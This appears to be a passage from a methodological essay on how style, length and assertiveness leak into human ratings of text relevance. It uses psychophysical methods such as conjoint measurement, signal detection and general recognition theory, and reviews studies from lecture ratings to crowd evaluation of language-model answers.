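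Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian ran pilot experiments to choose levels that looked roughly evenly spaced along each scale. Text researchers could run a similar pilot to avoid a grid in which, say, the clumsy and plain versions are nearly indistinguishable. The method can also be used with stimuli more complex than simple surfaces. *The Role of Unimodal Feedback Pathways in Gender Perception* applies it to combinations of faces and voices, where people judge which face is more masculine while the voice also varies.

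### Testing for a leak

An estimated leak of 11% could be due to chance. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared three models of each observer's choices. The log-likelihoods below are for observer RK, who judged bumpiness. A log-likelihood measures how probable the observer's actual choices are under a model, and values closer to zero are better.

| Model | What determines judged bumpiness | Free values | Log-likelihood |
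|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Bumpiness alone | 4 | −250.06 |
| Additive | Bumpiness, plus a fixed amount for each level of gloss | 8 | −238.24 |
| Full | A separate value for each of the 25 combinations | 24 | −230.77 |

Each model contains the one above it as a special case, so the log-likelihood can't get worse down the table. We therefore need to test whether it improves by more than chance would explain. If the extra values are useless, twice the improvement follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean equals the number of extra values.

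The additive model has four more values than the independent model, and twice the improvement in log-likelihood is 23.6, where chance would give about 4 (p < 0.0001). Gloss therefore contaminated RK's judgements of bumpiness. The full model adds another 16 values, and twice the improvement over the additive model is 14.9, where chance would give about 16, so there is no sign that the leak varied with bumpiness.

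Ho and colleagues tested six observers per task, so they required p-values below 0.008. By this standard, four of the six observers in each task showed a leak. Of the remaining four across the two tasks, three had p-values between 0.011 and 0.033, so their results are weak evidence that some people do not show the leak.

The additive model was good enough for five of the six observers who judged bumpiness, but for only three of the six who judged gloss. Ho and colleagues still considered it adequate for both tasks. Its predictions accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the full model's estimates, and the remaining differences showed no pattern shared across observers. Their conclusion looks safer for bumpiness than for gloss. For KK, who judged gloss, twice the improvement in log likelihood from the additive to the full model was 146, compared with the 16 expected by chance.

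The usual sequence of tests can also miss a leak. Bumpiness affected the gloss judgements of another observer, IZ, by amounts that varied with the level of gloss. The additive model could not capture this because it assumes a fixed effect for each level of bumpiness, and it was not significantly better than the independent model (p = 0.033). The full model was much better than either. Comparing the independent model directly with the full one, using the published log-likelihoods, gives a test statistic of 61.3, where chance would give about 20. This direct comparison is worth making whenever a study reports no leak.

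### Polish and the carpet answers

Suppose the same analysis of the carpet answers gives values of 0, 1.2 and 2.4 for low, medium and high fit, and 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for clumsy, plain and polished English. The noise σ is 1, and all these numbers are invented. Adding an answer's fit value to its English value gives the average impression it makes on a rater who is trying to judge only fit.

| | Clumsy (0) | Plain (0.3) | Polished (0.6) |
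|---|---|---|---|
| High fit (2.4) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Medium fit (1.2) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Low fit (0) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The contamination ratio is 0.6/2.4 = 25%. It would fall to 12.5% if the researcher replaced the low-fit answer with a much worse one that stretched the fit range to 4.8, even though raters would be just as susceptible to polish. It is more portable to report that polishing clumsy English raises the fit rating half as much as respecting the user's constraint about vinegar (0.6 against 1.2).

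The leak matters most when the better-fitting answer is the less polished one. The high-fit clumsy answer makes an impression of 2.4, and the medium-fit polished one, which suggests vinegar to a user who has none, makes an impression of 1.8. The difference is 0.6, so raters choose the better-fitting answer Φ(0.6) = 73% of the time. Without the leak, the difference would be 1.2 and they would choose it 88% of the time, so the leak raises the share of wrong choices from 12% to 27%.

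In this example, the majority still picks the better-fitting answer in every pair where fit differs, so a researcher who looked only at majority votes would find contamination only in pairs with equal fit. But people who train reward models or rank systems usually use the individual votes, so the extra wrong choices affect their results.

### From surfaces to texts

Ho and colleagues could estimate a separate scale for each observer because each one made 975 choices. That isn't possible with text. Someone who has chosen between two answers about the carpet will remember the choice and probably repeat it, so asking again adds little information. Perline and colleagues describe the same obstacle in mental testing, where a person's responses to a repeated question can't be expected to be independent. They pool responses from many people instead, and text researchers have to do the same.

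Pooling choices across raters can give a misleading estimate of the style effect if style influences some raters more than others. Suppose half the raters ignore style, while for the other half polish adds 1.2 to an answer, so that the average effect is 0.6. When two answers fit equally well, the first half choose the polished one 50% of the time and the second half choose it 88% of the time, or 69% overall. An analyst who treated all the choices as coming from one typical rater would convert 69% into a style effect of 0.5, which is below the true average and doesn't match any individual rater.

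The same level of fit or style can also mean different things for different prompts. In the gloss experiment, the third level of bumpiness came from the same settings every time. The levels in a text study are only ordered categories, and "medium fit" may mean a fatal error in one answer and a small inconvenience in another. The model allows for uneven steps between levels because it estimates a value for each one, but it cannot by itself account for steps whose size changes from prompt to prompt.

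A hierarchical model deals with both kinds of variation. It gives each rater and each prompt their own effects of fit and style, and assumes that these are scattered around a common average. For polish, for example,

effect for this rater and prompt = average effect + rater's deviation + prompt's deviation

The analyst estimates the average and the spread of the deviations together. A rater who judges only 20 pairs provides too little data for a separate estimate, so the model pulls that rater's values towards the average, more strongly the fewer data there are. The spread also indicates whether an average leak of 25% means that everyone is mildly susceptible or that a minority is choosing almost entirely by style. Retraining or replacing some raters would help much only in the latter case.

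To get an overall contamination ratio, the analyst should divide the average effect of style by the average effect of fit. Averaging each rater's own ratio is unreliable, because the denominator is near zero for a rater who barely responded to fit, which can make that rater's ratio enormous.

With three levels of each factor, the independent model has two average values to estimate, the additive model four and the full model eight. Free software can fit all three to a single observer's data. *Maximum Likelihood Conjoint Measurement* (Knoblauch, Maloney and Aguilar, 2026) documents an R package that needs only the choice on each trial and the level numbers of the two items. However, the package treats every choice as independent and estimates uncertainty by simulating new choices for the same pairs. For pooled text data, this would leave out the uncertainty from sampling particular raters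 and prompts. Researchers would do better to use general software for hierarchical probit models, or to resample whole raters and whole prompts.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

The full model tests whether the effect of style changes with the level of fit. Analysts often test this more simply by comparing percentages, as in the table below, which uses the invented carpet values. It shows how often answer A beats answer B when both have the same style, and how often A wins when it is polished and B is clumsy.

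| A's lead in fit | Same style | A polished, B clumsy | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| One level | 88% | 96% | 8 points |
| Two levels | 99.2% | 99.9% | 0.7 points |

Polish adds exactly 0.6 to A's impression in every row, but it raises A's win rate about three times as much when the answers fit equally well as when A is one level ahead. A can't win more than 100% of the time, so the gain shrinks as its win rate approaches that limit.

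Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that this problem affects much of experimental psychology. Researchers usually measure a response, such as the percentage of words people remember, to learn about something they can't observe, such as memory strength. If they know only that the response rises with the hidden quantity, an interaction in one may be absent or reversed in the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

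Rating scales have the same problem. If a high-fit answer already averages 6.5 out of 7, polish can raise it by at most half a point, even if it raises a low-fit answer that averages 3 by a whole point. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists such limits, along with yes-or-no outcomes, among the situations in which interactions appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that conventional regression tends to produce false interactions when its assumptions don't match the way the outcome was measured.

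In a two-by-two table, the only interactions that remain under every order-preserving change of scale are crossovers, where the order of one factor's levels depends on the other factor. For example, polish might raise the fit ratings of a high-fit answer but lower those of a low-fit answer, because a slick reply to the wrong question looks evasive. That interaction would remain because an order-preserving change of scale can't turn a drop in ratings into a rise. The possible interaction in the political debate study, where a dodge might have lowered a stumbling speaker's ratings much more than a fluent speaker's, is less robust, because a scale that spread out the top ratings could make the two drops equal.

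Larger tables can reveal violations of additivity that involve no crossover. In the ranking at the start of this section, improving either fit or style always raises a response's rank, so there is no crossover. But the ranking violates double cancellation, so no change of scale can make it additive. This is a good reason to include a third level of each factor.

Maximum-likelihood conjoint measurement chooses a scale by assuming that the noise is Gaussian and equally large for every pair. If that is correct, the analyst can interpret interactions that are not crossovers, but it may not be correct for text. Suppose that raters find clumsy answers harder to understand, so that the noise has σ = 1.5 when both answers are clumsy and σ = 1 when both are polished. One level of fit still adds 1.2, but the better-fitting answer now wins Φ(1.2/1.5) = 79% of the clumsy pairs, compared with 88% of the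 polished ones. An analyst who assumes equal noise will estimate a smaller effect of fit in clumsy English, 0.8 instead of 1.2, when raters were only less certain. One partial check is to have some raters judge the same clumsy pairs with unlimited time or a short glossary of the difficult phrases, and see whether the interaction shrinks.

The choice of scale also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Wagenmakers and colleagues are concerned with psychological processes, for which percentages can mislead. Someone who wants to predict how many votes in a dataset would change if every answer were equally polished should use percentages, because the goal is to count votes. Measured this way, polish does change more results among closely matched answers.

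### Adding a third factor

In these examples, "style" has been a single scale from clumsy to polished, but length and formatting may also affect judgements of fit. Sun, St-Amand and colleagues (2021), in *Visual perception of texture regularity*, extended the method to three factors. They varied the spacing, size and random displacement ("jitter") of the elements in a pattern, and asked observers which of two patterns looked more regular. Three levels of spacing, three of size and five of jitter gave 45 patterns and 1,035 pairs, including pairs of the same kind. Each of the five observers judged every pair four times.

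Jitter had by far the largest effect, as expected, since it is what makes a pattern irregular. Wider spacing raised judged regularity by only 7% of the jitter range, and larger elements lowered it by up to 7%. Although these average effects were small, spacing and element size both changed the effect of jitter in all five observers. Jitter made 1.87 times as much difference when the elements were close together as when they were far apart, and 1.51 times as much when they were large as when they were small. Sun and colleagues suggest that people judge regularity by the gaps between the edges of the elements, which would explain both results. The three-way interaction was significant for only one observer.

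A more recent study, *The influence of specular reflectance, albedo and shape on perceived gloss*, does the same for judgements of gloss, varying how strongly a surface reflects highlights, how light it is and how bumpy it is. Lightness and bumpiness both affected the judgements. Bumpiness had a strong effect on surfaces with weak highlights and hardly any on very glossy ones. Since the effect shrinks without reversing, a different scale for gloss might remove this interaction. Even so, averaging the leak from bumpiness across surfaces like these would understate it for the dull ones and overstate it for the glossy ones.

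For text, three levels each of fit, polish and length would make 27 answers and 351 pairs per prompt. As with the smaller grid, the researcher would need to spread these pairs over many raters and prompts. Pairs that differ only in length or only in polish are enough to show whether either one affects judgements at a given level of fit. To learn whether length changes the effect of polish, the researcher also needs pairs that differ in polish at each length, and enough judgements at each length to compare them.

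## Whether style changes what raters perceive or only how they answer

A contamination ratio of 25% can arise in two ways. Polish may make an answer seem more relevant than it is, or raters may perceive its relevance accurately but approve it more readily when it is well written. Better incentives might stop raters from favoring polished answers, but they are less likely to change how relevant an answer seems.

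### Hits and false alarms

Suppose raters read one answer at a time and say whether it addresses the question. Half the answers do, and the rest address a related but different question. A "yes" is a hit if the answer addresses the question and a false alarm if it doesn't. The results below are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
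| Plain answers | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Polished answers | 90% | 34% | 78% | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which, as Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, lets experimenters estimate how well people can tell two things apart separately from their preference for saying yes or no. The theory assumes that each reading of an answer produces an impression of relevance, which varies randomly along a normal curve. The rater says yes when the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of on-topic and off-topic answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

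d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(80%) = 0.84. For the polished answers, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(34%) = −0.41, so d′ = 1.69 and c = −0.43. A negative c means raters lean towards yes. When the writing is polished, raters are just as good at telling on-topic from off-topic answers, but they say yes more often to both.

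The same analysis works for AI judges. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether attempts to bias language models' judgements changed the criterion but not sensitivity, as the theory assumes. The assumption roughly held. In the 14 comparisons where the models could move in either direction, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in only three. Across a larger set of comparisons, changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by an average of 0.78, more than polish does in this example.

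### The same numbers from two causes

A change in c with no change in d′ can reflect a change in perception, though researchers have often taken it as proof that only people's decisions were affected. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. Ten simulated observers classified lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as short or long. The tails changed only the perceived lengths, and the threshold stayed at 6 cm, yet c changed and d′ did not. When Witt and colleagues simulated a shift in the threshold instead, they got similar results.

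The criterion measures the threshold's position relative to the two averages, so raising both averages has the same effect on it as lowering the threshold. The table below applies this to the invented ratings.

| | Average impression, off-topic | Average impression, on-topic | Threshold | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 0 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 20% | 80% |
| Polished, if raters lower their threshold | 0 | 1.69 | 0.41 | 34% | 90% |
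| Polished, if answers seem more relevant | 0.43 | 2.12 | 0.84 | 34% | 90% |

Witt and colleagues allow one exception, for experiments in which half the trials contain no signal. A manipulation that affects only how the signal looks can't alter those trials, so it changes d′. Off-topic answers don't meet this condition, because raters still read them and polish may make them seem more relevant too.

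Later researchers accepted the argument and looked for further evidence. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues showed 138 people lines and asked them either to classify each one as shorter or longer than a reference or to reproduce its length. People learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. The experimenters biased different groups with the Müller-Lyer illusion, unequal numbers of short and long lines, or unequal penalties for the two kinds of error. The effects below are in standard deviations.

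| Source of bias | Effect on classification | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Unequal numbers | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three manipulations changed how people classified the lines, but only the illusion clearly changed the lengths they reproduced. Reaction times also differed between the illusion and the other two manipulations, but Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues concluded that researchers could not use them to diagnose a single manipulation on its own.

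A text study could borrow this design by telling raters only after they read an answer whether to judge its relevance or report what it told the user to do. In the carpet example, the answer recommends vinegar to someone who has none. If raters miss the vinegar more often in the polished version, polish has affected how they read. If they report the vinegar correctly but still approve the polished version more often, the effect comes after reading. The cause would still be ambiguous, because a rater may think the vinegar matters less in a well-written answer or may simply be more lenient. Lines are easier to study because their length is a single quantity that people can reproduce.

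The two kinds of bias can also offset each other. In experiments with distorted faces, Gao (2024) found that people adjusted their decisions to compensate for biases in what they saw. Raters who suspect that good writing is swaying them might likewise demand more of polished answers, and the criterion could then be near zero despite two opposite biases.

### Garner's sorting test

The psychologist Wendell Garner approached the problem by measuring how fast people can sort items by one attribute while a second attribute stays fixed, varies in step with the first, or varies independently. He called the attributes *integral* if people sort faster when the two vary together than when the second is fixed, and slower when they vary independently, a slowing known as Garner interference. He called them *separable* if the second attribute makes no difference to sorting speed.

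*Circle size and diameter tilt* (Potts, Melara and Marks, 1998) describes the classic example, in which brightness and saturation interfere with each other when they belong to the same colour chip. When experimenters put the brightness to be judged on one chip and the saturation on another, people can attend to either one and ignore the other. Potts and colleagues found something similar with circles that contained a tilted line. Variation in the circle's size slowed people's judgements of tilt when the line touched the circle's edge, but not when it fell short.

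Separability can also depend on the viewer. Smith and Kemler (1977) report that fourth-graders sorted by colour or shape equally fast in every condition, while first-graders showed interference. A rating study could check whether experts and novices differ in the same way when they judge answers.

An answer can't have content without some wording, so its fit and fluency resemble the brightness and saturation of a single color chip. Researchers could test for interference by having raters sort one-sentence answers as on-topic or off-topic, in blocks containing only plain answers, only polished ones, or a random mixture. If raters took longer over comparable answers in the mixed blocks, they would be failing to ignore polish.

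That would not show that polish had changed their verdicts, or at what stage it had interfered. *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory* (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) points out that variation in the irrelevant attribute may briefly draw people's attention and slow them down even when they perceive the attributes separately. The paper recommends also comparing responses within the mixed blocks, where the context is the same for every item. If raters correctly accept 80% of plain on-topic answers and 90% of polished ones, for example, separability has failed, but this comparison doesn't show whether it failed in perception or in the decision.

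### General recognition theory

*Varieties of perceptual independence* (Ashby and Townsend, 1986) introduced general recognition theory, which extends signal detection theory to two or more attributes and defines these possibilities precisely. Each time a rater reads an answer, they form one impression of its relevance and one of its polish, which together make a point on a plane. Repeated readings produce a cloud of points, and the rater's decision rules divide the plane into regions, one for each possible rating. The theory distinguishes three properties.

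| Property | What it means for relevance and polish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual independence | For any single answer, the two impressions vary independently from reading to reading | On readings when an answer seems smoother, it also seems more relevant |
| Perceptual separability | Polishing an answer doesn't change how relevant it seems across readings | The polished version seems more relevant on average |
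| Decisional separability | Raters use the same threshold for relevance however polished the answer seems | Raters demand less relevance from an answer that seems polished |

The usual experiment is a two-by-two identification task. Raters see an answer that is on-topic or off-topic and plain or polished, and they report both attributes. The researcher counts how often raters give each of the four possible reports for each of the four kinds of answer. Because the analysis depends on mistakes, Soto and colleagues advise making the task hard enough to produce errors on about 25% to 35% of trials. For text, this means taking the off-topic answers from closely related questions and keeping differences in polish fairly small.

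These counts may look detailed enough to separate perception from decision, but often they are not. Suppose polish has no effect on how relevant answers seem. Raters nevertheless call an answer relevant when

perceived relevance + 0.2 × perceived polish > 0.84

If polished answers seem 2 units more polished than plain ones, they need 0.4 units less relevance to pass, so decisional separability fails. The same rule can be described using "apparent relevance", defined as relevance plus 0.2 times polish. Raters call an answer relevant whenever its apparent relevance exceeds 0.84, however polished it seems, so decisional separability holds. But polished answers average 0.4 units more apparent relevance than plain ones, so perceptual separability fails. Both descriptions predict exactly the same responses.

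Silbert and Thomas (2016), in *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences*, restate their 2013 proof that such a redescription always exists for one person's data in this task, if the clouds of impressions are normally distributed and straight lines separate the responses. The proof rotates and skews the plane until the lines are parallel to its axes, moving the clouds with them. The reverse is possible only in special cases, so many perceptual failures can't be recast as decisional ones. But a leak that raises on-topic and off-topic answers by the same amount, as in this example, can be described either way.

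Replacing yes-or-no answers with a rating scale doesn't solve the problem. Silbert and Thomas explain that the proof extends to rating scales and larger grids as long as the boundaries between successive ratings are parallel. Boundaries that weren't parallel would eventually cross, and the ratings would make no sense.

Soto and colleagues recommend analysing many people's data together. Their model assumes that everyone perceives the items in basically the same way, apart from differences in attention, but lets decision rules vary from person to person. A single redescription then can't straighten everyone's decision boundaries at once. Silbert and Thomas reply that each person can have a separate redescription, which gives a model with separable decisions and differing perceptions that fits equally well. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption of shared perception, which the experiment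 can't test. I find that assumption hard to accept for text, where a specialist and a beginner may get quite different impressions of the same answer.

### Changing the raters or the material

Incentives should be able to change a habit of answering, since penalties changed how people classified lines without changing the lengths they reproduced. But a general penalty for false alarms would not close the gap between styles. If it raised raters' thresholds by 0.43 for every answer, polished answers would return to about 80% hits and 20% false alarms, but plain ones would fall to 66% hits and 10% false alarms. Raters need feedback showing specifically that they approve too many polished off-topic answers.

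Even if such feedback works, that doesn't prove that style changed only how raters answered and not what they perceived. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues withheld separate feedback on "short" and "long" errors from people who saw the illusion, because it would have let them correct for what they saw. Training may also change perception itself. Soto and colleagues note that practice in sorting items into categories can affect perceptual separability.

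When style changes how appropriate an answer seems and raters can't correct for the effect, the researcher has to change what they read. The researcher can rewrite every answer in the same plain style, or list what each answer tells the user to do and have raters compare that list with the request. The second method is similar to showing brightness and saturation on separate color chips.

Researchers who only want cleaner labels from the same raters doing the same task can often ignore whether style changes what raters perceive or only how they answer. In the invented example, an answer halfway between off-topic and on-topic gets a yes from 50% of raters if it is plain and 67% if it is polished. With enough raters per answer, an analyst can use 67% as the cut-off for polished answers, whether raters lowered their thresholds or found the answers more relevant. The distinction matters if the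 researcher changes the instructions or the pay, because the old cut-off may no longer apply.

A loss of sensitivity damages labels more than a shifted criterion does. If raters had accepted 85% of polished on-topic answers and 45% of polished off-topic ones, d′ would be only 1.16. Even with the best possible criterion, a typical rater would then misjudge 28% of polished answers, compared with 20% of plain ones. Moving the criterion can't remove those extra errors, so the researcher would need more raters per answer or a question that is easier to judge.

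## What crossed experiments have found about human ratings of text

Psychologists crossed content with delivery in lectures and written arguments decades before people rated chatbot answers. Their experiments, and the few later ones on AI text, mostly measure how delivery affects approval, persuasion or judgements of truth. There is much less evidence on how delivery affects judgements of relevance.

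### Lectures with and without content

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor, introduced as Doctor Fox, give an entertaining lecture full of double talk and contradictions. His audience rated it favourably. The researchers took this as a sign that a charming speaker can make people feel they have learned something when there was nothing to learn. But they had no second lecture for comparison, and they didn't test the listeners or ask them how much they had learned. Peer and Babad later repeated the study with the original video and rejected the original researchers' explanation (*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*).

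Ware and Williams used the same actor again in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974) and crossed content with delivery. He recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, presenting versions with 26, 14 and 4 teaching points once with enthusiasm and humour and once flatly. Where the researchers cut content, they filled the time with stories, unrelated examples and circular discussion. The 207 students each watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test.

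| Teaching points | Rating, expressive | Rating, flat | Test score, expressive | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Expressive delivery raised ratings by an average of 17.5 points, and going from 4 teaching points to 26 raised them by an average of 9.2. The extra content raised ratings by 14.3 points when the actor spoke flatly but by only 4.1 when he was expressive, which was not statistically significant. Ware and Williams concluded that ratings of expressive lecturers don't reflect how much they cover. With about 35 students per lecture, however, the effect of extra content on those ratings could be anything from zero to about ten points.

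The interaction between content and delivery was significant, but the expressive lecture scored higher at every level of content, so the interaction was not a crossover. A questionnaire that spread out the top ratings more might have removed the interaction.

Expressive delivery also raised students' test scores by an average of 2.4 questions, slightly more than the 2.1 they gained from the extra content. Those who heard 4 points delivered expressively scored exactly as well as those who heard 26 delivered flatly. Four points can't have covered much of the test, so some of this gain may have come from students trying harder on it, a possibility Ware and Williams raise. Either way, students were partly right to prefer the expressive lecturer. But their ratings barely distinguished between the expressive lectures, despite a difference of three correct answers on the test.

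Marsh and Ware's later reanalysis, *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, suggests that this failure depends on whether students have a reason to pay attention. It compared students who had an incentive to learn with students who didn't. In the incentive condition closest to a real classroom, expressiveness changed only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content changed the ratings of his knowledge. Without an incentive, expressiveness had a bigger effect than content on every rating scale and on exam scores.

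All of these studies measure approval of a lecturer. They isolate the effect of how much he covered, but they don't test relevance, because every lecture was on the announced topic.

### The number, length and strength of arguments

Petty and Cacioppo varied people's motivation directly in a 1984 study of written arguments. According to a Japanese-language summary, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), 168 students read a case for making university students pass an exam before graduating. The case contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Half were told that the exam might start the next year, and half that it was ten years away.

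Students who thought an exam was ten years off were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, and the strength of the arguments made little difference. Students who might have to take the exam themselves were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones. The number of arguments had no effect on them on average, because adding strong arguments persuaded them more and adding weak ones persuaded them less. This is a crossover interaction, so a different rating scale would not remove it. A researcher who looked only at the main effect of number would have wrongly concluded that motivated readers don't care how many arguments they get.

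*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) presents a general theory of such results. When people are able and motivated to think about a message, they judge its arguments. As ability or motivation falls, they rely more on simple cues, such as the number of arguments or the attractiveness of the speaker. A paid rater who didn't ask the question and won't use the answer probably has little motivation, like the students whose exam was ten years away, and so relies more on these cues.

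Nine arguments contain more information than three, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer by presenting the same three arguments in either about 80 or about 160 words each. The long versions were wordier and more detailed, but students in a pretest rated them about as strong and as easy to follow as the short ones. The arguments opposed protecting the environment and were again either strong or weak.

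Wood and colleagues analysed responses from 120 students. They had first asked the students to list facts about environmental protection and things they had done about it, then divided the students into three knowledge groups by the length of their lists. Each student read one version of the message, gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale, and rated the message's validity, which combined how strong, careful, fair and convincing it was.

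Averaged across the groups, students rated strong messages 10.6 for validity and weak ones 5.9. They rated long messages 8.5 and short ones 7.9, a difference that was not significant, so length had at most a small effect on their judgments of the message itself.

Message length had more effect on participants' final opinions, at least among those who knew least. In that group, the long message moved opinions 1.5 points further than the short one, and strong arguments were, if anything, less persuasive than weak ones. In the most knowledgeable group, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, while strong arguments moved opinions 1.1 points further than weak ones.

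This fits the theory, but the evidence that the groups differed in their response to length is weak, because the interaction between length and knowledge was not significant (p < 0.17). The validity ratings also don't follow the same pattern. The most knowledgeable students rated long messages 1.4 points more valid than short ones, compared with 0.5 points for the least knowledgeable. Padding may raise knowledgeable people's ratings of a message without changing their opinions.

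### Mismatched and assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues applied this kind of experiment to AI text in 2023. Their raters, recruited on Prolific, judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from human-written references. Each text appeared in four pairs. To check raters' attention, the researchers included pairs in which one response came from the same model but answered a different prompt.

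Raters scored the mismatched response lower in over 97% of these pairs. This part of the study isolates relevance, and it shows that people notice when a response has nothing to do with the request. It doesn't show whether they notice subtler mismatches, because the wrong prompts were chosen without regard to topic.

Raters also wrongly marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression that affected their other judgements. Raters may instead have marked factual errors because they could check a news summary against the article on the screen, and every claim looks unsupported if the summary belongs to a different article. But that wouldn't explain the supposed self-contradictions, which a rater can check from the response alone. A halo effect, in which poor fit lowers judgements of truth, therefore probably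 explains at least part of the result.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a response's style affects how raters judge it. They gave five models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected 1,500 responses, including some written without these instructions. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity as a manipulation check. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses for errors themselves. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, that the raters and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error.

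| Instruction to the model | Crowd raters | Researchers | Crowd rate as share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Across the three levels of assertiveness, the researchers found more errors as responses became more assertive, while the crowd reported fewer. Complexity made little difference to how much the crowd missed. The results were similar for *inconsistency*, where a response misrepresents the request. The crowd marked it in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of authoritative ones, while the researchers marked it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Inconsistency is closer to a failure of fit than a factual error is, so assertiveness may also hide some kinds of poor fit.

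The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With 300 responses divided among five instructions, each had about 60, so 12.5% and 24.6% are roughly 6 and 14 responses. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. In the first experiment they also used the most common of the four judgements on each response, so an error that only one rater noticed was left out of the crowd's total. If they did the same in the second experiment, which had a similar setup, the table overstates how many errors individual raters missed.

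The instructions changed more than tone. Telling the models to sound uncertain raised their refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Removing the refusals leaves cautious answers only to the requests the models didn't refuse, perhaps the easier ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them. The study shows that people overlook more errors in these models' assertive responses. Showing that tone alone is responsible would require planting the same error in a cautious and an assertive version of one answer.

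Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness and complexity separately but never together, so their design was not fully crossed and can't show whether technical language makes an assertive error even harder to spot. The two were also not independent, since raters in the manipulation check judged simply worded responses less assertive.

Two of their smaller findings are useful for designing studies. The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to the errors than scores from people who had not been asked to look for errors. A checklist therefore changes how people answer a later general question. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, but raters may find good answers more assertive.

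The models in this study are long out of date, so their error rates don't indicate those of current models. The raters' behaviour is less likely to have changed. Hosking and colleagues also saw an early sign that this behaviour could affect models trained on human preferences. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on such preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

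### Factual errors, grammar and length

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six versions and at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One version was correct. Three had factual errors, with one minor error in the first, several minor errors in the second and several major errors in the third. The last two had no factual errors, but one had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English and the other had the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. The researchers checked every answer by hand and edited those that GPT-4 had got wrong.

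The major errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a practice called Floga, which combines yoga with playing the flute.

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 people compared the answers in pairs, covering every combination in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of these. They qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not by knowing the subjects. The results are Elo ratings, in which a 400-point difference again means ten-to-one odds. The table below averages the published scores to show how many points each flaw lowered an answer's rating.

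| Flaw | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 93 | 154 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 | 234 |
| Several minor factual errors | 39 | 147 |
| One minor factual error | −8 | 45 |
| Grammatical errors | 63 | 114 |
| Spelling errors | 40 | 34 |

Among crowd raters, halving an answer's length lowered its score almost twice as much as adding several major errors. Based on these scores, a 50-word answer should lose to a 100-word one 63% of the time, while an answer with several major errors should lose to a correct one of the same length only about 57% of the time. Bad grammar also lowered scores slightly more than major errors did. Among experts, major errors lowered scores the most, about twice as much as bad grammar. The expert scores are rough because some answer types appeared in only 28 of the experts' comparisons, so a score could easily be off by 60 points.

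Some of the preference for length was legitimate. Wu and Aji say it was to be expected, because the criteria for judging included the level of detail. The small penalty for factual errors is harder to justify. Raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

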